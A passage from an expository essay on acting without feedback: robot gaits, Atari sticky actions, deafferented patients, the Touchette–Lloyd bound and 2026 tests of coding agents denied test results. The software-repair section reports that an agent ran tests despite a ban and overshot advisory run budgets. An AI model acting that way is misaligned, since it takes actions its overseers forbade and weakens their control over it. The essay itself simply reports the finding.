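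The theorem also assumes a linear system, but a walking robot isn't linear, because its growth factor changes whenever a foot lands. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) shows how to estimate an average growth rate over a stretch of movement, but warns that this average may not be the rate of feedback the walker needs. It also notes that a machine can remain predictable while following the wrong path after a fault.

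### Machines that correct themselves

An agent needs no feedback to contain errors if the system's growth factor is below 1, and engineers can sometimes build such a system. Tad McGeer's *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990) describes two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope with no motors, sensors or computer. Gravity adds energy as the machine descends, and each footfall removes some. If one step is slightly too fast, the next footfall removes more energy than usual, so the machine returns to its regular stride. A large push can still knock it over, because the correction works only for small errors.

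*Self-organized attractoring in locomoting animals and robots* (Sándor and Gros, 2024) lists passive walkers alongside dead trout, which can swim upstream in the swirling water behind an obstacle. The passing eddies bend the trout's body in a way that pushes it forward, without any brain or muscle activity.

A robot can juggle without watching the ball. In *Open Loop Stable Control Strategies for Robot Juggling* (1993), Stefan Schaal and Christopher Atkeson studied a paddle that keeps a ball bouncing by moving up and down in a fixed rhythm. This motion corrects errors if the paddle is still rising but slowing down when it hits the ball. A ball that went too high arrives late, meets a slower paddle and gets a weaker hit, so its next flight is shorter. A ball that went too low arrives early and gets a stronger hit.

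The growth factor for this kind of juggling follows from the equations for a bouncing ball. Suppose the ball leaves the paddle at 70 per cent of its incoming speed, with both speeds measured relative to the paddle, and the paddle is slowing at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity when they meet. Each bounce then multiplies errors in height and timing by 0.7 on average, so they fall below a tenth of their original size after seven bounces. If the paddle is speeding up when it meets the ball, a late ball gets a harder hit, arrives even later the next time, and soon falls out of step with the paddle.

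### Robots that walk to a fixed rhythm

Walking and running also repeat the same movements, so a robot might be able to move its legs on a fixed schedule. Sándor and Gros note that open-loop control matters in predictable settings, such as when stick insects walk on flat surfaces, and in movements that end before a signal from the limbs could affect them.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested how well a fixed rhythm does on five standard simulated bodies. Each joint i follows a wave:

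qᵢ(t) = aᵢ·sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ.

Here qᵢ is the joint's intended position, aᵢ the size of its swing, φᵢ its place in the cycle and bᵢ its central position. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed during one half of the joint's cycle and at another during the other. All the joints share these two speeds. The whole movement is known before the robot takes its first step. A search program chose the numbers by trying many combinations and comparing their total scores, so the method used feedback between attempts but not within them.

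Raffin and colleagues compared these rhythms with several learning algorithms. The strongest overall was Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains a neural network to choose each action from the current sensor readings. The scores mainly reward moving forward:

| Simulated body | SAC, with feedback | Fixed rhythm | Fixed rhythm after three times as much search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 4,514 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
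| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 10,538 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4,039 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer (a jointed chain) | 240 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker (two legs) | 3,192 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

The fixed rhythm scored highest only on the swimmer, which cannot fall over. With equal training, it scored 23 to 47 per cent as much as SAC on the other bodies. Raffin and colleagues had expected it to do well on the swimmer, but were surprised that it worked for the hopper and the walker, which have to balance. On average, SAC has about 27,000 times as many settings as the fixed rhythm.

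The few settings have to suit the body. When Raffin and colleagues made all the swimmer's joints move in step, its score fell from 356 to −82, meaning it went backwards. The hopper's score dropped from 1,241 to 986 when both halves of its cycle had to run at the same speed.

They then transferred both kinds of controller from simulation to a real four-legged robot about the size of a cat, with springs between its motors and legs. SAC was faster in simulation, at 0.81 metres per second against 0.55 for the fixed rhythm. On the real robot, SAC reached only 0.04 metres per second, while the fixed rhythm reached 0.36, the fastest walk recorded for that robot. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that the simulated motors could follow but the real ones couldn't.

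This is weak evidence against feedback itself, because Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulated robot's properties during training so that the controller can't rely on exact values. But the result shows that a controller with feedback can depend on its model as heavily as a fixed plan does, and fail when the model is wrong.

Raffin and colleagues also disturbed the simulated robots. Noise in one sensor, or a sensor stuck at one value, sharply reduced SAC's score but had no effect on the fixed rhythm's. Random pushes, about fifty per run, reduced the fixed rhythm's score too. It could not respond to a push, and they acknowledge that open-loop control cannot get a robot back on its feet after a fall.

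Some feedback at a lower level also helped the fixed rhythm. The rhythm specifies where each joint should be, and a separate controller measures the joint's actual position and speed to calculate how hard the motor must push. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, since robots usually come with one. Their robots are open-loop in the same sense as a model that sends an instruction to a thermostat.

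### How much feedback adds on a slope

A more recent experiment measured how much feedback helps a soft robot, whose flexible legs are hard to model. In *SENSE-STEP*, de Kam, Shahabi and Della Santina (2026) built a four-legged robot with air-driven rubber legs and suction cups for feet. The cups measure how hard each foot presses on the ground, and a sensor in the body measures its tilt and acceleration. The team worked out a fixed gait by hand through repeated trials on the robot. They then trained a neural network to imitate that gait in simulation and improved the network with reinforcement learning while it received sensor readings.

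The trained controller was 41 per cent faster than the open-loop gait on flat ground and 91 per cent faster on a 5° slope. Both climbed the slope extremely slowly, with the open-loop gait moving at 0.116 millimetres per second, or about 42 centimetres an hour.

In a second comparison, de Kam and colleagues replaced the tilt, acceleration and foot-pressure readings with random noise. The trained controller with working sensors was faster than the version with noise, by 17 per cent on flat ground and 56 per cent on the slope.

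The second comparison shows smaller gains because it uses the same trained controller throughout and changes only what it senses. The first is between a trained controller and a hand-built gait, so it also includes any improvement that training made to the basic movements. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.41/1.17 = 1.21 on flat ground and 1.91/1.56 = 1.22 on the slope. So the trained controller would beat the old gait by about a fifth on either surface even if noise replaced the sensor readings. The rest of the gain came from the sensors, and it was about three times as large on the slope as on flat ground.

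Even the second comparison doesn't isolate feedback perfectly. A controller trained to rely on its sensors may do worse with false readings than one trained without any. Raffin and colleagues found that SAC coped much better with noise in a sensor when trained with that noise, because it had learned to ignore the sensor. But the soft robot's controller apparently kept its readings of air pressure and suction, so it still had some feedback. The best fixed gait for this robot could therefore be faster or slower than the version with noise.

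Suction mattered more than the surface or feedback. When de Kam and colleagues turned suction off, the robot made no forward progress on either surface, with or without feedback.

### Memorised Atari games

Researchers saw how far a fixed plan can go without noise when they tested learning programs on video games. In the 2010s, many of them used the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console. In the original version of the environment, a game always began in the same state and responded the same way to the same joystick movements. An agent could therefore score well by finding a successful sequence of movements and repeating it without looking at the screen.

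An agent that follows a fixed plan has mastered only one sequence of events in the game, so its score is weak evidence that it can respond to what it sees. Some researchers tried to stop agents from succeeding this way by making them wait a random number of frames, up to thirty, before acting. This created a few dozen possible starts, but everything after the start was still predictable.

Marlos Machado, Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed a stronger remedy in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018). With *sticky actions*, the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new one. If a memorised sequence changes direction twenty times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. An agent that watches the screen can notice that it has moved too far and compensate. Machado and colleagues found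 that sticky actions badly reduced the scores of a program that searched for fixed sequences, but had much less effect on programs that learned to respond to the screen.

Some blind policies still work under sticky actions. For example, a late movement does no harm when the agent only has to hold the joystick toward one edge of the screen. Memorised play fails when one late movement leaves the agent in the wrong place for the next, so that the error persists or grows, as it does in a system with a growth factor of 1 or more.

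### Moving without sensation

People normally feel where their limbs are, which lets them correct a movement without watching it. A few patients have lost this sense through nerve disease but kept their strength. John Rothwell and colleagues studied one of them, known as GO, in *Manual Motor Performance in a Deafferented Man* (1982). With his eyes shut, GO could still tap, touch his thumb with each finger in turn and draw shapes in the air. He could also produce different levels of force on request.

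*The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping*, a review of research on hand movements, reports that GO's performance broke down after about 30 seconds without vision. He found it hard even to keep a steady force for more than a second or two. He could still make short movements in empty space, but he could no longer perform long sequences or handle objects. Despite what he could do in the laboratory, his hands were "relatively useless" to him in daily life. He couldn't write with a pen, fasten his shirt buttons or hold a cup in one hand.

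Stored knowledge also seems to need updating. People usually tighten their grip on an object just as they begin to move it, before it can slip. *How predictive is grip force control* (2003) examined another patient, a woman with no sense of touch or limb position, and concluded that this kind of prediction requires at least occasional feedback to keep the brain's model of the body and the object accurate.

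The best measurements come from a man known as IW, who lost all sense of touch and limb position below the neck at 19. Over several years, he taught himself to move by concentrating and watching his limbs, although Sándor and Gros write that such a loss makes coordinated movement impossible. *The perceptions of force and of movement in a man* (1992) reports that with his eyes shut, he could hold a posture or continue a simple repeated movement, but couldn't make a new one.

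Miall, Haggard and Cole (2017), in *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, hid IW's hand from him and called out a series of 55 target angles for his wrist. They compared his error at the start of each movement with his error at the end. The slope of the line relating the two errors is 1 if a person turns the wrist by the planned amount regardless of where it starts, because the whole starting error carries over. The slope is 0 if the movement reaches the same final position from any start. The slope in effect measures the growth factor a for one movement.

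For six of the nine targets, IW's slope averaged 0.95. At that growth factor, errors accumulate until they are typically about three times the error added by a single movement. For one of those six, the slope was about 1.5, so the movement made the starting error worse. For the two outermost targets, the slope averaged 0.26. IW reached those two by contracting one set of muscles strongly while leaving the opposing set nearly idle, which brought his wrist to much the same place wherever it started. Seven people with normal sensation, who also couldn't see their hands, had an average slope of about 0.33 across all targets.

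IW could also use a position he reached reliably as an intermediate stop. In an earlier test, the experimenters moved his wrist to a random angle without his knowledge and asked him to bring it to a target. On many attempts he moved to a central position first. His average error was 5.1°, close to the 4.8° that other researchers had measured in people with normal sensation on a similar task. When Miall and colleagues told him to move directly to the target, using a new set of target angles, his average error rose to 8.6° and his final positions became nearly three times as variable. Moving to the centre first had removed most of the uncertainty about where his wrist was before the last, unchecked movement, as the wall did for the robot's position in the corridor.

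## Measuring what an observation is worth

Moving to the centre first gave IW a known starting position, which he could otherwise have got by glancing at his hand. The value of a glance therefore depends on how much an agent could have achieved without it. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd found a way to compare the value of an observation with what an agent can achieve blind, by measuring both in bits.

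### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a quantity is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A string of five tosses has 32 equally likely values, so identifying it takes five yes-or-no questions, and its entropy is five bits. Entropy is lower when some values are more likely than others. If the robot's charger is equally likely to be in either corner, its position has an entropy of one bit. If the charger is in the west corner nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if its position is certain, the entropy is zero.

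Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another:

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A).

Here H(X|A) is the average entropy that X still has for someone who knows A. Suppose the charger is equally likely to be in either corner, and the robot turns towards the corner where its camera shows the charger. If the camera is always right, the robot's turn reveals the charger's corner, so the mutual information between the turn and the corner is one bit. If the camera is wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A blind robot's turn doesn't depend on where the charger is, so the mutual information is zero.

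### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Let X be the state before the agent acts, A its action and Y the state afterwards. The agent has removed H(X) − H(Y) bits of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A),

where B is the most entropy that any blind policy could remove from any starting distribution. They call feedback control "essentially a zero sum game", because each bit the controller gathers lets it remove at most one bit more than the blind maximum.

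B depends on what the available actions do to the state. As Touchette and Lloyd explain, an action that merges states can remove entropy, one that only rearranges them leaves entropy unchanged, and one with unpredictable results can add entropy.

If a robot is equally likely to be in any of five cells, the entropy of its position is 2.32 bits. A sequence of moves can count as one action here if the agent chooses the whole sequence at the start. In the corridor, the six-move plan removes all the entropy, so B is 2.32 bits and the robot needs no observations. In the ring, every move only rearranges the cells, so B is zero. A robot that always finishes in cell 3 of the ring must therefore have used at least 2.32 bits of information about where it started.

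The proof sorts the cases by the action the agent takes.

1. Consider only the cases in which the agent takes some particular action a. In those cases the state has its own distribution, usually narrower than the original one, because the agent chose a in response to what it saw.
2. Within those cases, the agent does exactly what a blind agent would do if it always took a and started from the narrower distribution. No blind agent can remove more than B, so H(X|a) − H(Y|a) ≤ B.
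3. The same holds for every action, so it holds on average: H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
4. Someone who doesn't know which action the agent took is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Combining this with step 3 gives H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
5. Therefore H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B, and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information.

An agent that can observe the world is thus equivalent to a collection of blind agents, each working on a smaller problem, where the observation determines which of them acts.

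B can also be negative. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic system, x → rx(1 − x), in which small errors grow at every setting of r the controller can choose. At one of their target points, errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so a blind controller loses at least 0.59 bits per step. To keep x within an interval of a given width, a controller must then measure x to within about two-thirds of that width. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, a controller whose sensor divided the range into equal cells came close to this limit, while one whose sensor had bell-curve noise did noticeably worse.

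The data-rate theorem gives a similar minimum for linear systems. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) derives one for systems that change continuously, based on the rate at which their dynamics generate entropy without control. In a related result from physics, *Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation with Quantum Feedback* (2026) shows that feedback can lower the total entropy of a quantum system and its environment by at most the mutual information it uses.

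### A guessing game

The essay *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the theorem with a game. A computer picks a random string of five binary digits, and the player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A blind player should guess anything except 00000, for example 11111. Two of the 32 strings then lead to the output 00000, namely 00000 itself and 11111. A player who sees the first digit can copy it and guess 1 for the rest, which is right for two strings instead of one. Each further digit doubles the number of strings the player can guess correctly:

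| Digits seen | Strings that lead to 00000 | Entropy of the output | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.94 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 1 | 3 | 4.85 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 2 | 5 | 4.64 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 3 | 9 | 4.11 bits | 0.89 bits |
| 4 | 17 | 2.83 bits | 2.17 bits |
| 5 | 32 | 0 bits | 5 bits |

The fifth digit alone removes 2.83 bits, more than the other four together. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total but not the contribution of each new bit.

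To apply the theorem, we first need B, the most entropy a blind player can remove from any starting distribution. A blind player removes the most when the computer picks either 00000 or 11111 with equal probability. The string then has one bit of entropy, and guessing 11111 removes all of it, so B is one bit.

Suppose an observer sees only the computer's strings and outputs, and wants to know how much the player saw. A player who sees four digits removes 2.17 bits. Subtracting B leaves 1.17, so the observer can conclude that the player's guesses share at least 1.17 bits with the computer's strings, although they actually share four.

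The bound loses the other 2.83 bits in two places. Step 4 of the proof leaves out what the output reveals about the guess. When the player sees 1011 and guesses 10111, the output is 10110 half the time, which shows what the player saw. An observer who knows the guesses as well as the outputs can take this into account, and *Proof Explained*, the essay's sequel, shows that doing so improves the bound. It rises by 1.89 bits, to 3.06. The remaining 0.94 bits come from step 2, which allows for each guess removing a full bit without observation. From a uniform start, the guesses remove only a sixteenth of a bit on average once the player's four digits are known.

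An observer can also get a better bound by changing the test. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four digits is always right and removes all four bits of entropy, so the bound is three.

### Why the blind maximum covers every starting distribution

It would be more natural to compare a sighted agent with the best blind agent facing the same uncertainty. *Proof Explained* uses a harsher version of the game to show that the theorem would then be false. A correct guess still gives 00000, but a wrong one makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. In this version, a blind player can't remove any entropy from any starting distribution, so B is zero.

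Suppose the computer picks between two strings with equal probability, so the initial entropy is one bit. A player who sees which string it picked always guesses correctly, which reduces the entropy to zero. A blind player guesses wrong half the time, and the random replacement raises the final entropy to 3.48 bits. One bit of observation therefore lowers the final entropy by 3.48 bits.

The theorem still holds, because it compares the sighted player with B. The player removed one bit, B is zero, and the mutual information is one bit. But a single bit of observation can improve an agent's results by much more than one bit if it prevents a mistake that would create new disorder.

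### How fifty bits can unlock a million

Entropy measures how predictable the outcome is, but an agent may care more about how many different outcomes it can choose between. The researcher John Wentworth measured this as the number of bits an onlooker could learn about the agent's goal from the outcome, if someone gave the agent a random goal. An agent that can reliably produce any one of 2ⁿ outcomes has n bits of influence. Wentworth conjectured that observing k bits could add at most k bits of influence.

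Suppose a lamp has two switches and is on when their positions differ. One switch is set at random, and the agent controls the other. If the agent can't see the random switch, the lamp is on half the time whatever the agent does, so the agent has no influence. If it can see that switch, it can turn the lamp on or off at will, so one bit of observation gives it one bit of influence.

Wentworth then found a counterexample to the conjecture. A random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. The agent submits a password guess and a message. If the guess is right, the channel outputs the message, and otherwise it outputs all zeros. A blind agent guesses correctly once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so its influence is about a billionth of a bit. Seeing the password gives the agent 50 bits of information and raises its influence to a million bits.

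A single bit can also make a large difference. Suppose the channel accepts only messages whose last digit matches a hidden digit. Half of a blind agent's messages get through, which gives it about 500,000 bits of influence. An agent that knows the hidden digit has 999,999 bits.

One observed bit can more than double an agent's influence. Seeing the lamp's hidden switch, for example, raises the agent's influence from zero to one bit. The earlier figures suggest that doubling is the limit, since a blind agent could guess the bit and be right half the time. But guessing the switch's position doesn't help, because an onlooker can't tell the lamp's response to a right guess from its response to a wrong one.

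Some people who discussed the example objected that the lock accounts for most of the agent's influence. Whoever built the channel and connected the password to it had narrowed down what could happen before the agent arrived. The agent also has to know what the password opens, since a stranger who finds 50 digits on a scrap of paper gains nothing from them. All the agent's knowledge of the channel, added to the password, might exceed the influence it gained.

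This explains well where the influence comes from, but the conjecture still fails, because an agent may need very little knowledge to use a very large mechanism. A list of instructions for copying a million digits one at a time is longer than the message itself, but a single instruction to copy the next million digits needs only about 20 bits to specify the number. Laws of nature are also regular, so a short description of them covers an enormous number of cases. And the work that went into building a lock doesn't limit what an agent can do with the password now. The world already contains bank accounts, safes and computer systems that give large powers to anyone who has a short code.

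### Low entropy and success

The password example doesn't contradict the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which concerns how much an observation helps an agent reduce entropy. A locked channel outputs zeros almost every time, so a blind agent already leaves the output with almost no entropy, and knowing the password barely helps reduce it further. The password is valuable only to someone who wants a particular message to go through.

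Touchette and Lloyd regard the ability to limit a system's entropy as a prerequisite for controlling it, but they acknowledge that control requires more. A system can be completely predictable and still be in the wrong state. For example, the final position of a robot that always drives off a cliff has very little entropy.

This also makes the theorem less useful for detecting whether an agent observes. Suppose the guessing game has a reset button that always makes the output 11111. Pressing it removes all five bits, so B rises to five. Suppose also that a player sees the whole string and produces 00000 every time, which a player who doesn't look can do only one time in 16. The player who looks also removes five bits, and subtracting B leaves zero, so the theorem no longer gives any evidence that this player saw anything.

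Replacing entropy with expected utility, the average value of the outcome to the agent, would not fix this, because the analogous bound is true but trivial. Under that bound, an agent can gain no more than the best blind gain from any starting distribution, plus something for its information. The best starting distribution for a blind agent puts all the probability on the single most favourable state, where the agent already knows what to do. In the password example, the password would be certain to be the one the agent enters. The best blind gain is then the largest gain any agent could make, with or without information.

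Entropy avoids this problem because averaging affects it differently. An agent's expected utility is a weighted average over starting states and actions, so it can't exceed the largest term, but the entropy of a mixture can be higher than that of every distribution in it. For example, suppose a robot ends up in one of two corners, depending on where it started. Its final position is certain if we know where it started, but uncertain if we don't.

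For a fixed starting distribution, there is a more useful result about goals. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, and no blind policy succeeds with a probability above some smaller number b. Compare the agent with a blind double that takes each action equally often but ignores the state. Mutual information measures how much the agent's combinations of states and actions differ from the double's. A standard inequality in information theory then gives

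I(X;A) ≥ p log₂(p/b) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − b)).

For an agent that always succeeds, this simplifies to log₂(1/b). An agent that always opens the million-bit channel must have at least 50 bits of information about the password. In the game with the reset button, a player who always produces 00000 must have at least four bits. If a blind robot finds the charger half the time, a robot that finds it nine times in ten must have at least 0.53 bits, which is the amount the faulty camera provides.

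The inequality gives the least information that a level of success requires, but having that much doesn't guarantee that level. According to *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014), Stratonovich defined the value of a given amount of information as the highest expected utility an agent could obtain with it from a fixed starting distribution. The utility an agent actually obtains also depends on which information it gets. Suppose a prize is behind one of 1,024 doors, each labelled with a ten-digit binary number. An agent that sees the first five digits of the winning number wins one time in 32. An agent that sees the whole number half the time, and nothing otherwise, also gets five bits on average, but wins just over half the time. With the best possible five bits, an agent would win about 60 per cent of the time.

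Bits and utility match exactly in some forms of gambling and investment. Suppose a gambler bets repeatedly on a fair coin, with winning stakes paying double, and a tipster predicts each toss with 90 per cent accuracy. The gambler maximises long-run growth by betting 90 per cent of the money on the predicted side and 10 per cent on the other. The money then grows by a factor of about 1.44 per toss, or 2 to the power of 0.53, where 0.53 is the number of bits the tip carries about the toss. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) proves this equality between mutual information and the gain in growth rate for repeated betting. *The Shannon information of filtrations and the additional logarithmic utility of insiders* proves a similar result for an investor with inside information whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Both results depend on gains that multiply,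 so they don't give a general way to convert information into utility.

### Whether successful control implies a model

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model of their surroundings. This suggests that Conant and Ashby's classic theorem, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system," doesn't extend easily beyond its original setting.

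The Touchette–Lloyd theorem supports a narrower inference. If an agent removes more entropy than any blind policy could, the mutual information between its actions and the state must be at least as large as the excess. An observer can conclude this without looking inside the agent, but must know B, which requires knowing what every available action does.

An agent can share information with the state without having a model of it. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees shares information with the room's temperature, but it cannot predict the temperature an hour from now. An agent can also have plenty of information and misuse it. In the guessing game, a player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each has five bits of mutual information with the string. This player never guesses correctly, removes no entropy, and does worse than a player who guesses blind.

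The theorem also does not cover knowledge of how the world works, which blind agents depend on, because mutual information with the current state does not measure it. Goldberg's gripper has no information about the angle at which a part arrives, but the program that planned its squeezes needed an accurate description of the part's shape and of what each squeeze would do. *Proof Explained* lists a version of the theorem for this kind of knowledge as an open problem, along with versions for expected utility and for agents that must remember earlier states.

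*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about this other kind of knowledge. If an agent that can see the state performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its choices contain an approximate transition model of its environment. The paper also gives a procedure for extracting that model.

The procedure is to repeatedly offer the agent a choice between two goals that it can't pursue together. Suppose a lever sometimes jams. Someone could ask the agent either to get at most 40 successful pulls out of 100 or to get more than 40, with a different first action for each goal. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. Repeating the question with other numbers in place of 40 shows roughly how often the lever works, even if nobody has seen the agent pull it.

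Suppose the agent handles goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the true probability of some transition is P, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a transition happens half the time. If an agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, its choices can be used to estimate the transition's probability to within ten percentage points. The maximum error shrinks as the goals get longer. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful about these probabilities can be extracted from an agent that is only good at goals it must reach with its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but its choices needn't reveal how likely that action is to work.

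This result requires much more of the agent than the Touchette–Lloyd theorem does, because the agent must be competent at many goals rather than one. It also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, so the agent can never make a permanent mistake. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this line of work to agents that see only part of the state, and proves that good average performance requires a memory that works like a belief state.

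Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret an agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But these beliefs are part of the observer's description, and they may be trivial. The theorem is therefore compatible with systems that seem to have no model, and successful regulation alone is weak evidence of a substantial one.

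None of these theorems directly covers an agent that reaches many different goals with fixed plans. But if such an agent succeeded, it could not have corrected any errors along the way, so either the surroundings removed them, as the gripper's jaws do, or whoever made the plans could predict accurately what each action would do.

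## Testing language-model agents that cannot see the results of their actions

Language-model agents normally read the result of each action before choosing the next one. Several experiments published in 2026 withheld some or all of those results and measured how much worse the agents did. The drop in performance ranged from about one percentage point to complete failure, depending on the task.

### Repairing programs without running them

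Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of agents fixing software bugs. To measure the effect of running tests, they gave three agents the same 200 bugs under five sets of rules, for 3,000 attempts in all. Two of the agents were commercial products, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (running GPT-5.2). The third, the open-source OpenCode, ran a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Half the bugs came from SWE-bench Lite and half from SWE-bench Verified, two subsets of the same benchmark.

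The strictest rule banned agents from running the project's code. Others gave them a budget of one or three test runs, or only warned them that each run had a cost. The budgets were advice, and Claude Code still completed more than four runs per bug on a budget of one. The table gives the percentage of bugs each agent fixed:

| Agent and bugs | No runs | Budget of one | Budget of three | Warned of cost | No limit |
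|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Unlimited running raised the commercial agents' success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points. In 400 pairs of attempts, the agents fixed 21 bugs only with unlimited running and 16 only without any. Agents' behavior varies between attempts, so chance alone would produce some differences of this kind.

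Under the ban, Claude Code used 56 to 62 per cent fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and took 48 to 54 per cent less time. Codex used only 14 per cent fewer tokens on the Lite bugs and 1 per cent fewer on the Verified ones.

Claude Code also sometimes ran tests despite the ban, getting a usable result about 0.4 times per bug, compared with about five times when it had no limit. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified half with the test commands blocked. Claude Code then fixed 63 bugs, compared with 67 when it had no limit. That difference could be noise, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss of that size. Only one of its six comparisons was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five points.

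Under the ban, the agents could still read the code, so they lacked only the results of running it. A program's text determines most of what it will do, so a model that reads code well can often predict a test's result. Such a model is close to an agent that knows its starting state and can accurately predict what its actions will do, and that agent loses nothing without feedback.

Running the code did little to help the commercial agents find the fault. In more than 95 per cent of their successful repairs, they had edited the right file, whether or not they could run anything. They made only a single edit in 54 to 66 per cent of their attempts. Most failed repairs had passed the agent's own tests, so passing them was little evidence that a repair was correct.

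Lin and colleagues did not find that test runs mattered more for complicated bugs. Thirteen of the Verified bugs had official fixes with at least four separate changes. Claude Code fixed six of these without running code and three when it could run code without limit, though thirteen bugs are too few to establish much.

Extra feedback could lower OpenCode's actual results, even though it can't lower the best result an agent could achieve. On the Lite bugs, OpenCode produced some repair for 74 of 100 when allowed one run, but for only 50 when allowed unlimited runs. Its model can read only about 65,000 tokens at once, and test output took up much of that space.

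The models may also have seen some of the official fixes during training, which would make test runs look less useful than they are. Lin and colleagues compared the repairs that each agent wrote with and without running code, and found that they were identical for 24 per cent of bugs with Claude Code and 1 per cent with Codex. The agents were therefore not simply reciting stored text, but they could still have remembered the idea behind a fix.

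### Better tests

*ExecCritic* examined what agents gain from test results that don't depend on their own judgement. One agent writes a test from the bug report without seeing any repair. A program confirms that the test fails on the faulty code, then freezes the test so that the second agent, which writes the repair, can't change it to suit its work. After reading the test result, the second agent may revise the repair up to five times.

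In one example, a repair checked the type of an argument only when the argument wasn't empty, so it didn't check empty lists. An agent that overlooks the empty list when it writes the repair will probably overlook it again when it writes the test. The separately written test included an empty list, and the repair failed it. The agent then changed one condition, and the repair passed.

The results depended heavily on who wrote the tests. The next table shows how often one repair agent, running the model Qwen-3.5-35B, fixed the bugs in SWE-bench Verified using tests from different sources. A test counts as valid if it fails on the faulty program and passes on the official fix.

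| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| The Qwen model after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6, a stronger model | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's official tests | All | 69.4% |

Tests from the untrained Qwen model did more harm than good, because an agent that relies on a wrong test may turn a correct repair into a wrong one. The tests began to help when somewhere between 22 and 62 per cent of them were valid.

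The official tests raised success by 8.2 points for both the Qwen agent and a repair agent running GPT-5.6. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, they raised the GPT-5.6 agent's success by 11.8 points. Tests that GPT-5.6 wrote itself raised its success by only 4.2 points on the easier set and 0.7 on Pro. *ExecCritic* suggests that these tests helped less on Pro because its bugs involve more separate behaviours, while each generated test targets one.

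An agent in ordinary use would not have the official tests, which also help determine whether a repair counts as a success. The agents with tests also got more attempts at each repair, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Even so, the differences between the test sources are large enough to explain the small gap Lin and colleagues found. In their study, the only results withheld were from tests the agents had chosen, which were a poor guide to whether a repair was right.

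### How much of the result the agent sees

Feedback can be accurate and still say too little. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Run, Read Back, Refine*, tested an agent that writes scripts to operate commercial chip-design software. Whether a script works depends partly on the current state of the design and on rules that the software's documentation leaves out. They kept the model and the documentation the same, let the agent run its scripts, and varied what it got back. Each figure is an average over five runs of 449 tasks:

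| What the agent got back | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 17 | 274 s |
| Pass or fail | 71.9% | 43 | 682 s |
| Full output and error messages | 76.5% | 26 | 550 s |

Running scripts without seeing the results did not help, since an agent that couldn't run scripts completed 68.6 per cent of the tasks. Telling the agent only pass or fail helped slightly but was the most expensive kind of feedback, because the agent had to guess what was wrong after a failure.

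The detail in an error message matters for the same reason. Error messages from PyAether, one of the scripting interfaces, gave a line number 89 per cent of the time, while those from SKILL, another scripting language, almost never did. Showing the agent the full output instead of only pass or fail raised its score by 7.9 points on the PyAether tasks but by only 1.9 on matching SKILL tasks. The agent did much worse in SKILL throughout, but poor error messages can't be the main reason, since the gap was already 22.7 points when the agent got no feedback in either language.

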